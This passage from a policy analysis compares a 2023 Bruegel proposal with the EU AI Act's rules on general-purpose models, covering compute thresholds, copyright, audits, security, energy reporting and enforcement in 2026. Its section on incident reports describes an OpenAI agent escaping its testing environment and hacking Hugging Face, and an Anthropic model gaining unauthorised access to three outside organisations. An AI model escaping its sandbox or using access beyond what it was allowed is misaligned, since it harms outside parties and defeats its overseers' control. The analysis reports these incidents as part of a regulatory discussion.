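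This gives the EU's threshold some support. If lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ covers more Claude models, some must fall between the two, and the Act's presumption already applies to them. If the negotiators had adopted the 10²⁶ threshold suggested in July 2023, the presumption would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The figures do not show whether any frontier model falls below 10²⁵. Article 51 would still put such a model in the upper tier if benchmarks showed high-impact capabilities, but the Commission or the provider would have to evaluate it first.

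This is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to rank models by computation. GPT-4 took an estimated 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train, which may be as much as some far more capable models of 2026. The Anthropic figures give a regulator less reason to assume that a model trained with little computation will be unimportant, though they do not directly test Marcus's cautious claim that computing power gives some indication of a model's later importance.

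Other measures have problems too. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories pace their work partly by pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but objects to basing limits on it, because it misses much of what makes a finished model capable and is easy to game. The Act's measure does count reinforcement learning. Benchmarks come closest to measuring what the law is meant to regulate, but a developer cannot run them on a model it has not yet trained.

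CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank on regulation, criticises the Act for relying on one-dimensional numerical thresholds, which it sees as a departure from the technologically neutral approach of the original draft. Article 51 weakens this objection because it does not allow the Commission to treat the 10²⁵ threshold as the whole test. It also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance after improvements in algorithms or hardware.

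Between September 2024 and June 2025, the Commission's research centre coordinated work it had commissioned from outside experts on methods for classifying general-purpose models. The European Commission (2025) reports that this work informed its guidelines for providers. In one of the six resulting studies, Erben and colleagues recommend regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Given Anthropic's disclosure, reviewers should probably put more effort into evaluating models just below 10²⁵ than into finding a more exact number.

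### Reception and influence

In the Bruegel analysis, Marcus thanks Bertin Martens and Kai Zenner for "extensive helpful feedback". Zenner, Axel Voss's adviser, is the more significant of the two because Martens later described him as one of the Act's "co-architects" in the Parliament. The Washington International Trade Association reprinted the analysis, and so did the magazine *World Commerce Review*, under the shorter title *Adapting the EU AI Act to deal with generative AI*. The reprints suggest some interest among people who work on trade and business policy, but neither publisher helped draft the law.

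Similar content and close timing do not show that Marcus influenced the Act. Zenner could have passed the idea on, but the acknowledgement says that Zenner helped Marcus, and Marcus also took hints on criteria from Zenner's forthcoming article. The DSA was an obvious precedent for the two-tier structure, and the Stanford researchers had already applied its approach to foundation models in June 2023. The compute threshold, the most distinctive part of the final rule, came from people worried about dangerous capabilities, and its exact value was set in the trilogue.

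## Marcus's other recommendations compared with the law

Apart from the two tiers, Marcus made recommendations on smaller providers, copyright, outside checks, security, and standards. The final Act covers all of these, though rarely in the way he proposed.

| Subject | Marcus's proposal | The final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller providers | Risk identification, lighter testing and documentation | Documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of training content |
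| Copyright | Amend the 2019 Copyright Directive and settle when royalties are due | A policy for respecting opt-outs, with no rule on royalties |
| Outside checks | Perhaps audits, or mandatory incident reports instead | Incident reports from upper-tier providers, and a Commission power to evaluate models |
| Security | Heavy investment, including against bribery | "Adequate" cybersecurity for upper-tier models |
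| Standards and energy | International benchmarks and common energy indicators | European standards, and energy figures for the authorities |

### Smaller providers

Marcus would have kept three duties for every provider, but the Act requires only one of them, documentation, from the lower tier. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

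The technical documentation must include the testing process and the results of the model's evaluation, but Article 53 does not say how much testing a provider must do. The list of required contents, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, also includes methods for detecting biases in the data, "where applicable". The level of detail required depends on the "size and risk profile of the model". Marcus similarly wanted lighter burdens for less important models, but he wanted to adjust the testing rather than the documentation.

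The difference matters for the twelve-person firm whose model misreads Hungarian medical notes. Article 53 requires the firm to give the medical company enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model. The firm should disclose the weakness if it knows about it, but if it has never tried the model in Hungarian, it has nothing to disclose and has arguably broken no rule. The reduced testing Marcus recommended might have caught the error, depending on what the Commission asked small firms to test in its guidance.

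The firm would have even fewer obligations if it released the model under a free and open-source licence and published its weights (the numerical values a model learns in training). Lower-tier providers that do this do not have to produce either set of documentation. Marcus listed openness among his criteria for SFMs but did not propose this exemption. The exemption makes some sense because anyone can test a model they can download, but they cannot tell from the weights how little Hungarian medical text the developer used.

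For small providers, then, the law is lighter than the scheme Marcus proposed partly to protect them.

### Copyright and the opt-out

Copying a protected work normally requires its owner's permission, and training a model involves a lot of copying. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive exempts text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections to find patterns. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has reserved the right, for example with a machine-readable notice on a website. A newspaper that opts out can refuse AI developers or charge them for a licence. Otherwise, it cannot claim payment for copying that the exception covers.

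Marcus thought the exception seemed to permit training in principle but had not resolved the issue in practice. He wanted the AI Act to amend the Directive to specify the permitted uses and the conditions for royalties. This was probably unrealistic by July 2023. The Parliament had asked only for a public summary of copyrighted training material, so reopening the Directive would have added a new dispute to talks that were already difficult.

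The Act does not change the Directive. Article 53 requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The law firm Steptoe (2024) explains that this duty applies wherever the training took place, as long as the provider puts the model on the EU market. Without this rule, a developer could avoid European opt-outs by training its models outside the EU.

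Article 53 refers to the opt-out, which implies that the exception can apply to model training, but it does not settle how far. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, a German music rights society. It held that the exception did not cover song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised and could reproduce. Earlier that year, in a publisher's case against Google, a Hungarian court had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the exception covers training a chatbot. Marcus wanted legislators to answer such questions, but the legislators left them to the courts.

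The training summary helps rightsholders more modestly. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it will let them better assess what types of content a developer used and how far the developer respected the conditions for lawful mining. The summary lists all large publicly available datasets the developer used. A novelist might recognise a dataset known to contain pirated books, but a photographer may still be unable to tell whether a particular picture was used, and neither gains a right to payment. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only sketchy information or none.

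### Audits and incident reports

Marcus left open whether a provider's internal quality management was enough, or whether SFMs needed outside audits before release and outside evaluations afterwards. Experts were scarce, so he wanted regulators to draw on the work of researchers and civil society. He also suggested that mandatory incident reports for SFMs "might be a good alternative", perhaps using a framework the OECD was developing.

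Article 55, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, makes upper-tier providers responsible for evaluating their own models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Annex XI calls for a description of "internal and/or external" adversarial testing, so the Act itself does not require outside testers.

The voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is stricter on this point. According to the European Commission, the code's Safety and Security chapter concerns only the few providers in the upper tier. The chapter commits signatories to using independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the provider cannot find anyone suitable. The last exception suggests that the shortage of experts was still a problem two years after Marcus wrote.

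Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can also evaluate a model itself, either to judge compliance when the provider's information is insufficient or to investigate the systemic risks of an upper-tier model. It may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

A European Commission implementing regulation sets out the details. It took effect on 10 August 2026 and allows access to the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). The Commission can also tell a provider to switch off logging that would track the evaluators' access, when necessary to protect the evaluation. Otherwise, the provider could learn from the logs which tests the evaluators use and prepare its next model to pass them.

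Experts must keep trade secrets confidential, as Marcus wanted. When judging their independence, the Commission considers their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous twelve months. This is a reasonable precaution, but it may shrink the pool of experts further, because many people who can test an advanced model have probably worked for a company that makes one.

None of this requires an audit before release, since a provider does not need the Commission's approval to put a model on the market. In urgent cases, however, the Commission can order interim measures, including measures to prevent a model's release, based on prima facie evidence of an infringement.

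The Act did adopt mandatory incident reporting. Upper-tier providers must report relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay". The code adds deadlines, such as five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. The OECD published its common reporting framework in February 2025, but Article 55 does not refer to it.

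Incident reports are a poor substitute for audits because they come after something has gone wrong, though they can help a regulator decide where to look. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information.

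Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents, and its wording gives some support to both sides. The definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, which might cover an unreleased model being tested. But Article 55 requires upper-tier providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use.

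### Security and bribery

Marcus wanted the law to require SFM providers to invest heavily in safety and security. He considered cyberattacks on leading AI laboratories a major risk and thought research on guardrails and alignment (getting models to behave as intended) received too little money. He also warned that external security would not be enough if people could get access to a model through bribery.

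Article 55 requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for an upper-tier model and its physical infrastructure. It doesn't specify how much a provider must spend, which seems right, because a company could spend €50 million on security and still leave a copy of its model on a badly protected server. But "adequate" is as vague as "appropriate" was in the Parliament's text.

The Act does not directly address Marcus's complaint about research funding. Providers must mitigate systemic risks, but a company can do that with existing methods and leave others to pay for better ones. A spending requirement might have helped, although companies would have had an incentive to relabel ordinary product work as safety research.

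Article 55 does not mention bribery either. The code comes closer, because it requires signatories to plan for insider threats and lists measures such as background checks on people who could access unreleased weights. These checks have limited use against bribery, since an employee can pass one and take a bribe a year later. Restricting how many people can copy the weights would probably help more.

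Security was among the first subjects the Commission raised once it could enforce these rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop humans or AI from stealing a model. Marcus gave hackers and bribed staff as examples, but did not discuss the possibility that a model might help in its own theft.

### International standards and energy

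Marcus argued that regulators would need internationally agreed frameworks, technical standards and benchmarks to identify SFMs. The same tools could help document the environmental effects of large models, and common indicators would let people compare them.

The EU identifies upper-tier models by its own criteria. The Act relies on European harmonised standards for showing compliance, and a provider that follows one is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. Until such standards exist, providers can rely on the code or show compliance by other adequate means. An international agreement would spare companies from meeting different tests in different countries, but waiting for one would have left the EU's upper tier undefined.

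The Act follows Marcus more closely on energy. Annex XI requires providers to document a model's "known or estimated energy consumption". A provider that does not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources it used.

Such estimates are a weak basis for comparing efficiency. Suppose two developers each train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP. One uses hardware that performs 5×10¹¹ operations per joule once all overheads count, and the other uses hardware that is half as efficient (both figures are illustrative):

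10²⁵ ÷ (5×10¹¹) = 2×10¹³ joules ≈ 5.6 GWh

10²⁵ ÷ (2.5×10¹¹) = 4×10¹³ joules ≈ 11.1 GWh

If both developers applied the same average conversion rate to their FLOP count, they would report the same consumption even though one used twice as much electricity. Marcus points out that the carbon footprint also depends on how the electricity was generated. Annex XI does not require developers to report this.

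Article 53 allows the Commission to set measurement methods that make the documentation "comparable and verifiable", which is close to what Marcus wanted. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the Commission has consulted on such methods and on a possible energy and emissions label. The consultation covered both the training and use of models, and the Commission recognised the need for data on electricity and hardware. A label would make up for a large gap in the present rules. Providers must give the energy figure to the authorities on request but need not publish it, and providers of open-source models in the lower tier do not have to document it at all.

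### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) lists the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters only for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

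A start-up with a turnover of €5 million could be fined up to three times that amount. *Safer and more transparent AI*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), says that fines take account of proportionality for small and medium-sized firms. The burden on small companies, which concerns Marcus, therefore depends partly on how the Commission uses its discretion.

The Commission first used its powers in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the first formal requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. This fits Virkkunen's statement to Euractiv, published two days later, that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Accounts of the date differ, possibly because some coverage, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026),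 appeared on 1 September.

Accounts of the number differ because the requests covered different subjects. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia received requests. According to Euractiv, the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright, including developers that had not published the training summary. It asked some of the most advanced developers about security, outside evaluators and the monitoring of released models. Mätzler confirms that upper-tier providers received additional questions about Article 55. So the two-tier structure has already affected what the AI Office asks each company.

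If a company does not reply, the Commission can send another request, and it can fine the company if that also goes unanswered. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), a Commission spokesman said on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" AI models in extreme cases. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, while civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement.

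The AI Office has few people for this work. Shortly before its new powers took effect, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that its evaluation unit had 36 staff. That is roughly one for each company that received a request in August. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission is recruiting more.

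The office also has outside help of the kind Marcus recommended. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure tool that people working with AI providers can use to report violations. Companies that build on general-purpose models can complain about the models' providers through a separate channel. The medical company in the example could do so if the model's developer refused to explain the model's limitations.

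### The Digital Omnibus on AI

In 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law intended mainly to simplify the Act and delay parts of it. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 marks no amendments to Articles 53 or 92, so the basic duties of model providers and the power to evaluate models are unchanged. The changes mostly concern finished AI systems.

The Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. It also bans, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

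Because of the delay, model developers' duties begin before those of their customers. Under Article 53, the developer of the model behind the hiring tool already has to give the toolmaker information about the model, unless the open-source exemption applies. But the toolmaker's duties as the provider of a high-risk system do not begin until December 2027, so until then the AI Act does not require it to test the tool for bias against applicants with foreign names.
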